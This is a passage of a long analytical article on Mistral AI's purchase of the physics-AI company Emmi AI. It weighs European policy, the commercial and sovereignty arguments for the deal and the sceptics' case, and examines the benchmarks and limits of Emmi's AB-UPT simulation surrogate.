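European industrial policy was already moving in the same direction before the deal. On 8 October 2025 the European Commission published its Apply AI Strategy, a plan to get companies and public bodies to use more AI. Manufacturing is one of its priority sectors, and TahawulTech described the purchase of Emmi as complementing that push. The Commission promised to support advanced models and agents adapted to particular sectors, including manufacturing, and encouraged public bodies to buy European AI, especially open-source products.

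Austrian business had asked for something similar. In its response to the Commission's consultation, the Austrian Economic Chamber wanted research money to go first to applications in strategically important sectors (WKO, 2025). It listed industrial manufacturing, robotics, energy, cars and aviation, and asked the Commission to involve the leading companies in each. Emmi's technology serves several of these sectors.

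The Commission planned to mobilise only about €1 billion for the whole strategy, mostly by redirecting existing programmes, and to spread it over sectors from health care to farming. Mistral alone raised three times as much in September 2026. Companies and investors could see from the strategy where policy was heading, but its funding had probably not paid for much engineering software by the time of the Emmi deal.

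France followed in June 2026 with a plan worth €655 million, about twice the reported price of Emmi and a little over a fifth of Mistral's September round. The plan and a viral joke about Mistral's chatbot brought the company much public attention at the time. *« On s'est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes how Mensch used that attention to announce a new open-weight model.

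Governments may help Mistral more as customers and shareholders than through such plans. In May, two weeks before the Emmi announcement, Mistral announced a partnership with the Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution. According to Szczepanski, the partnership goes beyond access to AI tools. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, owns shares in Mistral. Luxembourg also bought shares in September, in a funding round co-led by the Scaleup Europe Fund. The Commission set up this fund with private investors to finance companies at the stage where European money usually runs out, the gap that Holle and Brandstetter complained about. The fund's money came too late to give Emmi an alternative to selling, but it may give the next such company one.

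The most ambitious proposal is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission put forward on 3 June 2026. It would create four levels of assurance for cloud services to help public bodies decide which ones they can safely buy. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that American providers cannot legally meet its standards for sensitive government work. The obstacle is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are abroad.

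Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion expect the act to change much less. In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), they conclude that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up a European alternative. They argue that the Commission presents dependence on foreign clouds as a question of sovereignty but addresses it with the methods of information-security regulation. They also think that the legal threshold, which refers to "the preservation of public order", leaves out much of what public bodies do. Both accounts could be right, because the strictest levels could exclude American companies but apply to very few purchases, in which case most public money would go where it goes now.

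The act was still a proposal on 18 November, when the European Parliament last updated its briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Several European organisations support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory and worry about losing access to the market. A week before that update, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the Parliament were pushing to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers. The Parliament and the member states could still tighten or weaken the text.

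Even a strict version of the act would do little directly for Emmi's technology. The purchasing rules cover cloud services for public bodies, but the main customers for crash, wing and turbine models are manufacturers, most of them private, and they could still use Amazon or Microsoft. Mistral could benefit indirectly by renting out its data centres to governments and using the income to support the rest of the company. But the act is only weakly connected to a carmaker's choice of simulation software, so the sovereignty case for buying Emmi should not depend on it.

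### How FrenchWeb's view became conditional

By September, FrenchWeb was asking what it would take for the European approach to work. *Avec 3 milliards d'euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (FW.MEDIA, 2026), its article on the €3 billion round, argues that Mistral has changed its trade. An AI laboratory recruits researchers, gathers data and buys computing time, but a company that also runs infrastructure has to find land, secure electricity, install thousands of processors, keep them working and replace them before they are out of date.

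Each layer Mistral adds gives it more to sell but also brings new costs, competitors and dependencies. For example, having its own data centre means Mistral does not have to rent an American cloud, but it also means buying more American chips. FW.MEDIA concludes that the sovereignty Mistral promised must now become an industrial reality, which implies that it was not yet one in September.

According to the article, Mistral had not disclosed whether the €3 billion included share sales by existing shareholders, which would leave less to spend on development.

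In October FrenchWeb was more favorable, but its support was still conditional. It recalled that Emmanuel Macron had made Mistral the standard-bearer of French innovation, a role it called too big for so young a company, and that critics had pointed to a gap between the political rhetoric and reality. It now saw the repositioning taking shape in computing capacity, business software, well-chosen acquisitions and industrial partnerships, and thought the execution deserved praise. Large 4 did not yet match the best American systems, but FrenchWeb considered it good enough to keep Mistral competitive. In its view, the outcome would depend on product quality, running costs and client adoption. Mistral also had to make its various businesses support one another without taking on the constraints of all of them at once.

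FrenchWeb returned to the subject of adoption nine days later, when Mistral bought the product company New Material. *Avec New Material, MISTRAL veut maîtriser le passage du modèle au produit* (2026) notes that a model may be able to analyse a document or write code, but somebody still has to build the tool that a company will use every day.

Emmi's technology is probably one of the easier parts of the plan to judge by these conditions, because a manufacturer can run a crash model with little compute and compare its predictions with those of a solver it already trusts. If European carmakers come to rely on such models, FrenchWeb's industrial reality will exist in at least one field, but European ownership will not have made much difference if they try the models and go back to their solvers.

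## The sceptical case: a retreat presented as a strategy

Sceptics and supporters of the sovereignty case both start from the fact that Europe cannot match American spending on general-purpose AI. The sceptics conclude that Mistral moved into industrial engineering because it was losing elsewhere, and called the move a strategy afterwards. Even so, some of them think Mistral is making good use of a weak position.

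### Lost ground in general models

In June 2026, the columnist Matt Asay asked in Le Monde Informatique whether Mistral had already lost or had worked out where to reposition itself (*Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?*). Asay admitted to not having thought about the company for a year or more. In Asay's picture of the market, OpenAI had the public's attention, Anthropic had the developers, Google had strong models and products to put them in, and everyone else had to explain why they were still in business. Asay called this picture unfair but not entirely false. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, had made Mistral's lag more obvious. Asay would not bet on Mistral if the market were only a race to build the biggest and most versatile model.

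*Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, an article on the French programmers' site Developpez.com, similarly describes Mistral as a direct competitor of OpenAI that lost ground for lack of computing power and money, then became a specialist in European sovereignty. Sacra's *Mistral Pivoting to Sovereign Platform* identifies the trigger as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose strong, free models changed what buyers expected of open models in cost and quality. Mistral responded by relying more on selling private deployments and support.

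In the sceptical view, buying Emmi was a further step away from competing with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Next Web wrote that Koyeb and Emmi gave Mistral areas where it could hold its position on a European scale while it left the wider race to those three companies. Patience also thought Mistral was unlikely to lead that race and considered industrial engineering easier to defend.

The order of events only partly supports the sceptical case. Mistral's first client was the bank BNP Paribas in 2023, when Mistral had 15 employees, and the bank now runs Mistral's models on its own premises, according to VentureBeat (2026). Mistral was therefore selling to large companies before it faced pressure from DeepSeek, although its emphasis on engineering came later.

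Mistral has also kept building general models. Rakt reported in *Le grand coup de Mistral* (2026) that Mensch suggested in September that the next one could narrow the gap with American models very significantly. When Mistral presented Large 4 on 6 October, Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, ranked France third in the world for the power of its AI models. Three days later Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored Large 4 at 38, which made it the best model from outside the United States and China but put it behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Both reports can be true because a ranking of countries counts China once, however many Chinese developers are ahead of Mistral.

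In an essay on 15 October, Mensch called leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake", according to Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*. Mistral planned to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. This is hard to reconcile with a retreat, but also with the praise of Emmi as a turn to specialisation. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, is among those who think Europe has more to gain from using frontier AI than from building it. Ifri had argued in 2025 that the real opportunity was in adapting models to the needs of particular industries. Buying Emmi fits that advice well, but Mensch also wants to keep developing frontier models.

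The sceptics are right that Mistral has lost ground, but wrong if they mean that it has withdrawn. Its best general model ranks behind free Chinese ones, so it needs to offer something that clients cannot download. That is a plausible motive for buying Emmi AI, but a purchase made for defensive reasons can still be a good one.

Asay also thought it was wrong to focus on the race for the biggest model. He expected companies to start demanding the same security, predictability and control from AI as from their other computer systems, and he saw this as a real advantage for Mistral. He had a personal connection to the company, since Brian Hall, its new head of marketing, had once hired him at Amazon's cloud business. But events that June supported his point. The US Commerce Department temporarily cut off foreign access to Mythos, and Nolan (2026), in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat.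 Could Mistral be the answer?*, describes how this made Mistral look like Europe's most viable alternative. She still judged its models uncompetitive with the American leaders and with some Chinese ones.

### Famous clients and no sums

When Mistral launched its industrial product in May, it named large manufacturers as partners but gave no contract values or revenue target. The Next Web pointed out that Airbus, BMW and the electricity company EDF each have substantial AI programmes of their own. Mistral's product might replace part of that work or only run alongside it as a pilot. Companies of that size can run pilots with several suppliers without buying from any of them.

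The client list was also less impressive than it looked. Mistral named Airbus, BMW and ASML, while The Next Web listed Airbus, BMW, EDF and the shipping group CMA CGM. CMA CGM had already been a client for over a year, and the work VentureBeat described was a search system that processes audio and returns alerts within 15 seconds, which involves no engineering simulation. ASML is Mistral's largest shareholder, so it has an interest in the product's success. An ASML representative told the launch audience about a solution "120 times faster" than the existing one, but in VentureBeat's account the example concerned field engineers diagnosing faults in machines rather than predicting how a new design will behave.

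Patience was more favourable, writing that these were "not small pilots". He cited slow simulation and sensitive data, which are good reasons for a manufacturer to buy but do not show that any had bought much. He too wanted to see measurable deployments and published results, and warned that industrial partnerships often take a long time to produce them.

Suppliers often keep contract values confidential, so Mistral's silence about them is weak evidence of poor sales. The launch is also little evidence of demand either way, because it took place nine days after the Emmi announcement, too early for the combined company to have sold much.

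### Too many layers at once

VentureBeat ended its report on the launch by asking whether Mistral's "sprawling ambition" would become a durable business or stretch the company too thin. Mistral then had 1,000 employees. At the same event it presented an agent for office work and programming, a new data centre and the industrial product. It also described a family of speech models, its next large language model and services for six governments, from Luxembourg to Morocco. Mensch told the press that Mistral was also exploring the design of its own chips. Patience advised treating the chip work as exploratory, because companies with far more money have struggled to bring such chips into production quickly.

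The delay to Large 4 may be a sign of strain. Lample said on 28 May that it would arrive during the summer, in a couple of months at most. Mistral presented it on 6 October, about ten weeks after the end of July. But delays of this length are common among AI developers, and this one may have had nothing to do with the number of projects Mistral had.

Mensch answers that a company has to "own the full stack" to deploy AI in large organisations. A manufacturer can then get the model, the computers and the specialists from one supplier, and VentureBeat suggests that no American rival is willing or able to offer the same combination. Mistral has also simplified part of its range by merging its separate models for images, reasoning and coding into one, Medium 3.5.

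Emmi adds little to Mistral's commitments compared with data centres and frontier models. Its staff of about 30 would be some 3 per cent of Mistral's workforce, and they already knew their field. The larger worry is that serving Emmi's clients could require a lot of work from the rest of Mistral's staff.

Torsten Volk, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, warns in TechTarget's *Mistral's €3B round shows value beyond AI benchmarks* that growth becomes harder and margins less attractive if every client needs extensive custom engineering. He thinks investors can reasonably back Mistral without expecting it to top the benchmarks, but says the September funding round does not prove the economics. He also notes that OpenAI has open-weight models that clients can run and adapt themselves.

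### Small public support

Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard* (2026), an interview with three experts, appeared shortly after the French government announced €655 million for AI. Atlantico's introduction calls the sum derisory beside the hundreds of billions going into AI in the United States, and suggests that it may have come too late. While Europe deliberates, the United States and China are setting the lasting structure of the world's AI industry.

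Mensch broadly shares this diagnosis. According to *AI: Mensch's Realism vs. Brussels' Rhetoric* (Szczepanski, 2026), he told the French National Assembly in May that Europe lacked investment, faced administrative obstacles, lagged in energy and failed to use public purchasing as an industrial weapon. He said Europe had roughly two years to build its own AI infrastructure. Nolan reports that he gave this warning to a largely empty room.

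The comparison with American spending is somewhat unfair, because it sets one government's programme against mostly private spending. Comparing Mistral's private funding with that of its American rivals would be fairer, and the gap would still be enormous. But the argument about spending applies mainly to frontier models and data centres, not to the much smaller physics models.

Mensch's complaint about public purchasing is more relevant to Emmi. The French state owns EDF and buys military aircraft, so it could create demand for European engineering software without subsidies. If it does not, Mistral will have to win these clients on price and quality alone.

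### Why should a language-model company own physics AI?

Mistral's own description of physics AI raises a further objection. In May, the company wrote that physics AI "is not an LLM [large language model] trained on simulation data" and that the architectures, training objectives and evaluation methods are fundamentally different.

Mistral's experience with text gives it no obvious advantage in predicting how a bumper folds, because physics models are trained and judged differently from language models. A language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text, while a physics model learns to match a solver's results. Engineers can measure the physics model's errors in millimetres or degrees, but judging a language model's answer often requires a person or another model.

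Other groups have built physics models without a language-model company. The Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* (2025) describes two, Walrus and AION-1, from the research group Polymathic AI. Polymathic's researchers hope that training on many kinds of physics, rather than on text, will help with unfamiliar problems, because what is new to one field may be routine in another. Emmi also developed its models as a small independent company.

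A sceptic could add that simulation-software companies would be more natural owners of Emmi than Mistral. The Next Web lists Siemens and Nvidia among the competitors in this field. Siemens already sells engineers the programs they use to draw and test designs, so it can add a fast physics model to a tool they know, while Mistral has to connect its model to other companies' software.

Mistral's case for owning Emmi AI is that physics AI is most valuable alongside the rest of a manufacturer's AI systems. Clients, computing power and agents could connect the two businesses.

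The shared clients are a real benefit, but a sales partnership could have provided much of it. The computing power probably matters less than it seems, because Crashtral is small enough that Emmi could have trained it on rented processors.

A language model can already send requests to a physics model that another company owns, so Mistral does not need to own one to use it. Ownership could help if Mistral wants to train agents to design things. The physics model would score each change an agent tried, and this training would be easier to organise with both teams in one company. But Mistral has not yet shown that agents can do this work well.

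These links justify close cooperation, but they do not quite show that Mistral had to buy Emmi for about €300 million. A better argument for ownership is that a rival such as Siemens might otherwise have bought the company and stopped it from working with Mistral. That is a reasonable motive, but it has little to do with technical similarity between language and physics models.

### Four questions that separate the readings

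The three readings overlap. Mistral could have bought Emmi because it was losing ground and still sell manufacturers a good product that makes them less dependent on American suppliers. But each reading depends on different answers to four questions.

| Question | Commercial reading | Sovereignty reading | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the technology work well enough? | Yes, on clients' real designs | Yes, and well enough that manufacturers need no foreign substitute | Either answer will do, though a no would strengthen the case |
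| Will manufacturers buy it from Mistral? | Yes, repeatedly and at a profit | Yes, widely, even if Mistral earns little | No, or only as pilots and costly custom projects |
| How independent is the stack? | Enough to meet clients' demands on data and control | Enough that no foreign government or supplier could shut it down | So little that sovereignty is mainly a sales argument |
| Do the acquisitions follow an industrial plan? | Yes, they improve what Mistral sells to the same clients | Yes, they build capabilities that European industry can rely on | No, they are scattered attempts to find a market |

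Both favourable readings depend on the technology working. The sceptics can accept that it works, because a good crash model would not by itself show that Mistral can sell it profitably or was the right owner. Heavy dependence on American chips would defeat the sovereignty reading, but the commercial reading would still hold if clients accepted that dependence.

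## How Emmi's models work and what the tests show

Most of the public evidence on how well Emmi's technology works concerns one model, AB-UPT (Anchored-Branched Universal Physics Transformer). A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, but this one processes points in space instead of words. The team built it on a simpler model from February 2024, published it in a machine-learning journal in 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, one of the field's main conferences.

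### From a CAD file to a flow field

A solver needs a mesh that fills the air around the car. Bleeker, Dorfer and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralCFD*, the first version of the AB-UPT paper, put the time to build one at about an hour for DrivAerML, a public dataset of detailed car simulations. AB-UPT skips this stage because it needs only points on the car's surface, which software can take from the CAD file in seconds. The newsletter article *13. Multi-branch transformers with AB-UPT* explains the architecture, which works roughly like this:

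1. The geometry branch condenses the shape. It picks some of the surface points at random, and each of these "supernodes" collects information from its neighbours within a fixed radius. The supernodes then exchange information with one another, so each one also reflects the shape of the whole car.
2. The surface branch starts from anchors, which are randomly chosen points on the body where the model predicts pressure and friction. The volume branch has its own anchors in the surrounding air, where the model predicts pressure and velocity. Both branches take information about the shape from the geometry branch.
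3. The anchors exchange information within their own branch and with the other branch, over several rounds. This matters because the pressure on the rear window depends on the wake behind the car, and the wake depends on the shape of the rear window.
4. In the last layers the two branches work separately, and a final step turns each anchor's numbers into physical quantities.
5. The user can then ask for the value at any other location, called a query point. The model calculates it from the anchors and the location's coordinates.

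AB-UPT also builds one physical law into its output. Vorticity, the local spin of the air, is the curl of the velocity field, and the divergence of a curl is always zero. AB-UPT predicts a smooth field around each point and computes vorticity as the curl of that field, so its output always follows this rule. A network that predicted vorticity directly could break it. The guarantee is fairly narrow. Nothing similar forces the model to conserve momentum, for example, and it has to learn most of the physics from solver runs.

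### Why 149 million cells fit on one GPU

Mistral AI reports that AB-UPT can handle 9 million surface cells and 140 million volume cells on a single GPU, which the anchors make possible.

Points exchange information through attention, the central operation of a transformer. For each point, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It compares the point's query with the keys of other points, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the other points' values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of each list. Computing QKᵀ takes the most computation because the matrix has an entry for every pair of points.

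If all 149 million points attended to one another, each layer would need 149 million × 149 million comparisons, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁶. AB-UPT takes keys and values only from the anchors. With 16,384 anchors in each branch, a typical setting, every point needs 16,384 comparisons within its branch, for a total of about 2.4 × 10¹², roughly 9,000 times fewer. Doubling the number of cells doubles the work, whereas with ordinary attention the work would quadruple.

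Training needs even less computation because it uses only anchors. Two sets of 16,384 anchors need about 540 million comparisons within the branches. Memory is not a problem either, because query points do not affect one another. The GPU can process them in batches and hold only the anchors and the current batch.

*AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (Alkin, Kurle and colleagues, 2025) reports a prediction time of 33.6 seconds for a car with 3 million surface points and 45 million volume points. At the same rate, 149 million points would take about 105 seconds. A designer who only wants drag and lift doesn't need most of the volume points, and predicting the full surface took 2.1 seconds.

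A possible weakness is that a few thousand anchors could miss fine detail between them. An independent comparison suggests that this costs little, at least for pressure on the surface of a car. Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *CarBench*, from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, scored AB-UPT on 10,000 points per car and then on every point of the full surface mesh, about 455,000 on average. Over 61 cars, the relative error rose only from 0.131 to 0.135. (This measure is the square root of the summed squared errors, divided by the same quantity for the true values.)

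### Tests on cars and aircraft

The final paper, *AB-UPT*, covers car simulations with 33 thousand to 150 million cells and reports better accuracy than competing networks. The paper's first version gives a baseline for drag and lift, with AB-UPT's predecessor reaching an R² of about 0.97 for both on DrivAerML. R² is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values, so a perfect model scores 1.

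An R² of 0.97 may be less useful to a designer than it sounds. If the drag of the test cars has a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the typical error is still about 1.7 per cent. A designer could use such predictions to tell a good shape from a poor one, but not to rank two good shapes that differ by 1 per cent.

In their October 2025 report, Alkin and colleagues tested the current model on two datasets from the simulation company Luminary Cloud. SHIFT-SUV has about 2,000 full-size simulations of an SUV with either an estate or a fastback rear, and Honda advised on which dimensions to vary. SHIFT-Wing has 1,698 simulations of a NASA research aircraft, reduced to its fuselage and wing, at 50 and 85 per cent of the speed of sound. For both datasets, the team trained on a random 80 per cent of the simulations and kept 10 per cent for testing. This left about 200 SUV simulations for testing,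 but only 56 aircraft simulations at the higher speed.

The team compared AB-UPT with Nvidia's DoMINO, a plain transformer, and Transolver, a transformer designed for physics. The table gives the average surface-pressure error in pascals.

| Model | Estate cars | Aircraft at Mach 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| DoMINO | 42.9 | 743 |
| Transolver | 8.0 | 30.7 |
| Plain transformer | 7.7 | 19.3 |
| AB-UPT | 7.4 | 18.6 |
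| AB-UPT, larger (cars) or trained for longer (aircraft) | 6.5 | 17.7 |

AB-UPT did best, but its standard version was only about 4 per cent more accurate than the plain transformer. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from using a well-trained transformer. AB-UPT has a clearer advantage in speed. According to the newsletter article, the plain transformer was also a close second in the original paper, but was around 100 times slower.

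The report also gives the error on estate cars as 0.0064 per cent of the pressure. This is correct, but dividing by the full atmospheric pressure of about 101,000 pascals makes the error look small. The air hitting a car at 30 metres per second adds at most about 550 pascals, and the error is a little over 1 per cent of that, which is still good.

Drag and lift come from adding up the forces over the whole surface:

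F = ∮ (−(p − p∞)n + τ) dS

Here p is the pressure at a point on the surface, p∞ the pressure far away, n the direction in which the surface faces and τ the friction. Emmi AI's *AB-UPT Sets New Benchmarks Across Major CFD Datasets* (2025) reports an average drag error below 1 per cent for cars. For the aircraft, R² rounded to 1.00 for both forces, with a worst error of 2 per cent, but the average error in local friction was about 13 per cent. The total forces can be accurate even when the local values are not, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the sum. The model would serve an engineer comparing total drag well, but one trying to find where the flow separates from the wing would need accurate local friction.

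The team also retrained the Mach 0.85 aircraft model on smaller subsets of the data. With 56 training cases, the model still predicted lift accurately, although its errors grew as the data shrank. The team also found that a model trained on the solver's own mesh did much worse when given an ordinary, evenly spaced surface mesh.

This happened because Luminary's solver refines its mesh around sharp features such as shock waves. The positions of the mesh points therefore contain information about the solution that a designer with a new shape would not have. The team fixed this by taking the anchors from evenly spaced points during training and using the solver's mesh only for the query points. Accuracy recovered, and the model could predict drag and lift from CAD geometry in 0.6 seconds. Any published result that relies on the solver's mesh deserves some suspicion for the same reason.

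### The transonic wing study

In *Going with the Speed of Sound*, Paischer, Cotteleer and colleagues (2025) studied how far AB-UPT can generalize beyond its training data. They simulated 29,727 cases, varying the wing's span, taper, sweep and root width, the airspeed, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). They used 25,727 cases for training, 1,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing: 1,000 chosen at random, 1,000 from an unseen region in the middle of the range and 1,000 from its outer edge.

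On the random cases, AB-UPT's relative error in surface pressure was 0.52 per cent, the same as Transolver's and far below PointNet's 10 per cent, an older network's result. The two transformers differed more on vorticity, where AB-UPT's error was 10.2 per cent and Transolver's 12.9 per cent. On the outer-edge cases, AB-UPT's pressure error rose to 0.76 per cent, while R² remained at 1.0 for lift and 0.998 for drag.

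The team then ran 248 extra simulations of one new wing, with angles of attack up to 30 degrees in either direction and sweep angles up to 70 degrees. The training data stopped at 10 degrees of attack. On these simulations, R² fell to 0.911 for lift and 0.804 for drag. The drag figure means that the typical error is about 44 per cent of the spread between cases, which is too large for choosing between similar wings. Accuracy fell gradually beyond the training range. The curves of drag against lift stayed close to the solver's up to about 20 degrees of attack, and diverged more once the sweep exceeded 50 degrees.

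In another experiment, the team withheld the wing's dimensions from the network, and the error hardly changed because the points already describe the shape. Withholding the airspeed and angle of attack raised the pressure error from about 0.5 to nearly 11 per cent. A client therefore has to record the operating conditions of its old simulations as well as the geometry.

The study probably makes the task easier by using wings that all share one symmetrical cross-section, with no fuselage or engine. The team also used AB-UPT's errors to find failed simulations, which they removed from the dataset. Manual inspection confirmed that these runs were faulty, so removing them was reasonable, but choosing them this way could slightly favour AB-UPT.

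Other researchers have begun to use the dataset, including in *FSAN* (2026), which presents another network for predicting aerodynamics and notes that the dataset's licence excludes commercial use. A manufacturer can therefore study the method on the public data but would need permission or its own simulations to build a product.

### Models for grains and plasma

*NeuralDEM* (2024) applies similar ideas to granular materials. A conventional simulation follows every grain and collision. For 250,000 particles flowing through a hopper for 40 seconds, it took three hours on 16 processor cores. The fastest version of NeuralDEM took 1.4 seconds on a GPU, about 7,700 times faster, but much of that speed-up comes from the hardware. On the same 16 cores, NeuralDEM took 41 seconds, which is about 260 times faster than the conventional simulation and almost real time. NeuralDEM also does less work,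 because it predicts the bulk movement of the material rather than following each grain.

*GyroSwin* (2025) predicts turbulence in the hot plasma of a fusion reactor. *5D Neural Surrogates for Nonlinear Gyrokinetic Simulations of Plasma Turbulence* (2025) explains that turbulence carries heat and particles towards the reactor wall, and that estimating this reliably requires simulations in five dimensions, three of space and two of velocity. GyroSwin was more accurate than simplified numerical methods and remained stable over 100 time steps. But its errors accumulate from step to step, and it predicts a single outcome, although turbulence is chaotic and has a range of possible outcomes. The model shows that the group's methods apply to more than cars and wings, but it is basic research, far from anything Mistral sells to manufacturers.

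### When a surrogate pays

A simple formula gives the number of designs at which a surrogate becomes cheaper than the solver alone. Suppose engineers want to screen K designs, and one solver run costs s. Without a surrogate they pay Ks. With one, they pay for N training runs, for the training itself (T), for K predictions at a cost of p each, and for V solver runs at the end to check the best designs. The surrogate is cheaper when

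Ks > Ns + T + Kp + Vs, which means K > (Ns + T + Vs) / (s − p).

In a hypothetical case, a team needs 500 solver runs to produce training data and 20 to check the model's predictions. Training takes as much computing as 30 solver runs, and predictions take almost none. The break-even point is then 550 designs (500 + 30 + 20). Screening 200 designs would take nearly three times as much computing as using the solver alone, while screening 5,000 would take about a ninth as much.

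These numbers are plausible for some industries. *Ground-Wing* (2026), a dataset paper on racing-car wings, notes that motorsport teams need hundreds of geometry iterations within months. Such a team would be close to the threshold and might not save any computation in its first season. The estimate that training takes as much computation as 30 solver runs may well be too high. AB-UPT trained on the SUV data in 13.5 hours on one GPU, which is equivalent to 30 runs of 27 minutes each on that GPU, and detailed simulations take far more computation than that. However, a team usually trains a model several times before it finds good settings.

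Reuse changes the result much more than the training cost does. The next table keeps the same illustrative assumptions except where stated.

| Situation | Designs needed to break even |
|---|---|
| One project, starting from nothing | 550 |
| One project, with 56 training runs instead of 500 | 106 |
| One project, with 500 usable runs already in the archive | 50 |
| Ten projects sharing one model without changes | 73 per project |
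| Ten projects sharing one model, each adding 50 runs and a short retraining (cost: 3 runs) | 126 per project |

The figure of 56 training runs comes from the aircraft experiment, where all the designs belonged to one family. A more varied set of designs would probably need more runs. The last row is perhaps the most realistic for Mistral, because a new vehicle or wing will usually need some simulations of its own.

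Some evidence suggests that this kind of reuse works. Bleeker and colleagues first trained AB-UPT's predecessor on 4,000 car simulations that were less detailed and took less computing, then on the more detailed ones in DrivAerML. With half the DrivAerML simulations, it slightly outperformed a model trained from scratch on all of them. With all of them, its error was 40 per cent lower than that model's. Alkin and colleagues found that training on estates and fastbacks together gave better results for both than training on each alone.

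But combining data doesn't always help. Training on both aircraft speeds at once didn't improve results, and training on full-size and quarter-size cars together became unstable. Researchers are now trying to reuse models across more varied problems, as in *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates* (2026). How well this works will largely determine whether a supplier can sell one model to many clients.

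The calculation leaves out when the training simulations are run and how accurate the model is. Engineers can run the simulations before the project starts, so they may save time even where they save no computation. But a less accurate model needs more checks. If the surrogate's error is 1 per cent and 200 candidates score within 1 per cent of the best, 20 checks may well miss the best design. With 200 checks, the break-even point rises to 730.

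### Where surrogates fail

The best-known limit of these models is that they can be less accurate on shapes unlike those in their training data. Elrefaie and colleagues tested this with two versions of Transolver, which are close to AB-UPT in design and accuracy. On familiar types of car, their relative error in surface pressure was about 0.15. When the researchers trained them only on estates and notchbacks (saloons with a separate boot), the error on fastbacks was about 0.49. The models did much better on other unfamiliar types, with an error of 0.17 on notchbacks after training on estates and fastbacks. But the fastback test also had the smaller training set, so unfamiliar shapes, lack of data or both could explain its higher error. AB-UPT might do better, but the researchers did not include it in this test.

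Mistral's crash model had the same problem with an unfamiliar pickup truck, so a surrogate model is likely to be least reliable on really new designs.

The models are less accurate on rare cases, even when the designs are of a familiar type. Most estates in the SUV data had strong downforce, and the model's lift predictions were noticeably worse for the few that did not. Paischer and colleagues found the largest errors on wings with high drag. Those errors matter less when the aim is a low-drag design, but engineers also run simulations to find out when a wing will stall or a part will break. Such cases are rare in most archives, so a model can get them wrong and still have a very low average error.

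Averages can also hide local errors. Zafar (2026), of the manufacturer Turkish Aerospace, warns of this in *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations of Wing and Aircraft* for shock waves, the thin layer of air next to the surface, and wakes. In the worst test case of the October 2025 aircraft study, AB-UPT predicted the pressure well on two of three slices through the wing, which implies it was less accurate on the third.

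Optimisation makes such errors more dangerous. A program that searches thousands of shapes for the lowest predicted drag will tend to pick some whose drag the model has underestimated. The chosen design is therefore likely to have more drag than predicted, even if the model is unbiased on average. This is a good reason to run the solver on the best candidates and add the results to the training data before searching again.

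Certification sets a higher standard than design work. A manufacturer has to show that one particular aircraft or car is safe, and a low average error over hundreds of others doesn't show that. Solvers make errors too, but engineers can examine them, for example by refining the mesh to see whether the answer changes. Asking AB-UPT for more points adds detail but doesn't make the underlying prediction more accurate.

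*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of AI in research, argues that a surrogate should not silently replace the simulator. It recommends that an AI system recognise when a case lies outside the training data and run the full simulator instead. This would help, but such cases are hard to recognise reliably. Zafar's method is more cautious because it uses the surrogate's prediction only as the solver's starting point. The solver still has to reach its usual tolerance, so engineers can judge the result as they would any other. This saves only part of the solver's time, but may be worthwhile for the final checks.

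Mistral's position is close to this. In October 2025 Emmi had described AB-UPT as "capable of replacing traditional CFD solvers in design and optimization workflows". In May 2026 Mistral wrote that physics AI would handle most of the design loop, with traditional solvers "reserved for verification and edge cases". The two statements are compatible, but Mistral's better describes what the tests support.

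### How strong are the comparisons?

Published comparisons often make a new model look better than it is, because the alternatives are weak. DoMINO's error on the estate cars was nearly six times AB-UPT's, but the plain transformer almost matched AB-UPT, so the large gap is mostly due to DoMINO's poor performance. Elrefaie and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark of car models for testing only three networks on 48 cars and leaving out the most accurate networks. Comparisons with solvers can have the same problem. Comparing a GPU with 16 processor cores multiplied NeuralDEM's apparent speed-up by about 30.

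CarBench is the best independent check on AB-UPT. It tested eleven model configurations on 1,154 unseen cars from DrivAerNet++, the largest public dataset of its kind. AB-UPT had the lowest relative error, at 0.136, compared with 0.146 for a large version of Transolver, and was the more accurate of the two on 89 per cent of the cars.

That result used a trained model that AB-UPT's developers supplied. When Elrefaie and colleagues trained AB-UPT from scratch on only the benchmark's training data, its error was 0.154, higher than that of two versions of Transolver. The developers may have tuned the training better or used additional data. Either way, AB-UPT's lead seems to depend at least as much on how the developers train it as on its architecture.

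Emmi published its architecture, and its rival PhysicsX says in *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics, Part II* that its own car model follows the same broad pattern. If the training makes the difference, the people who know how to do it are probably worth more to Mistral than the model.

CarBench covers only surface pressure at one airspeed, and leaves out drag, lift and the flow around the car. Its errors look far larger than Emmi's, mainly because it measures pressure relative to the surrounding air, while Emmi's percentages are made smaller by dividing by atmospheric pressure.

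### From research datasets to production

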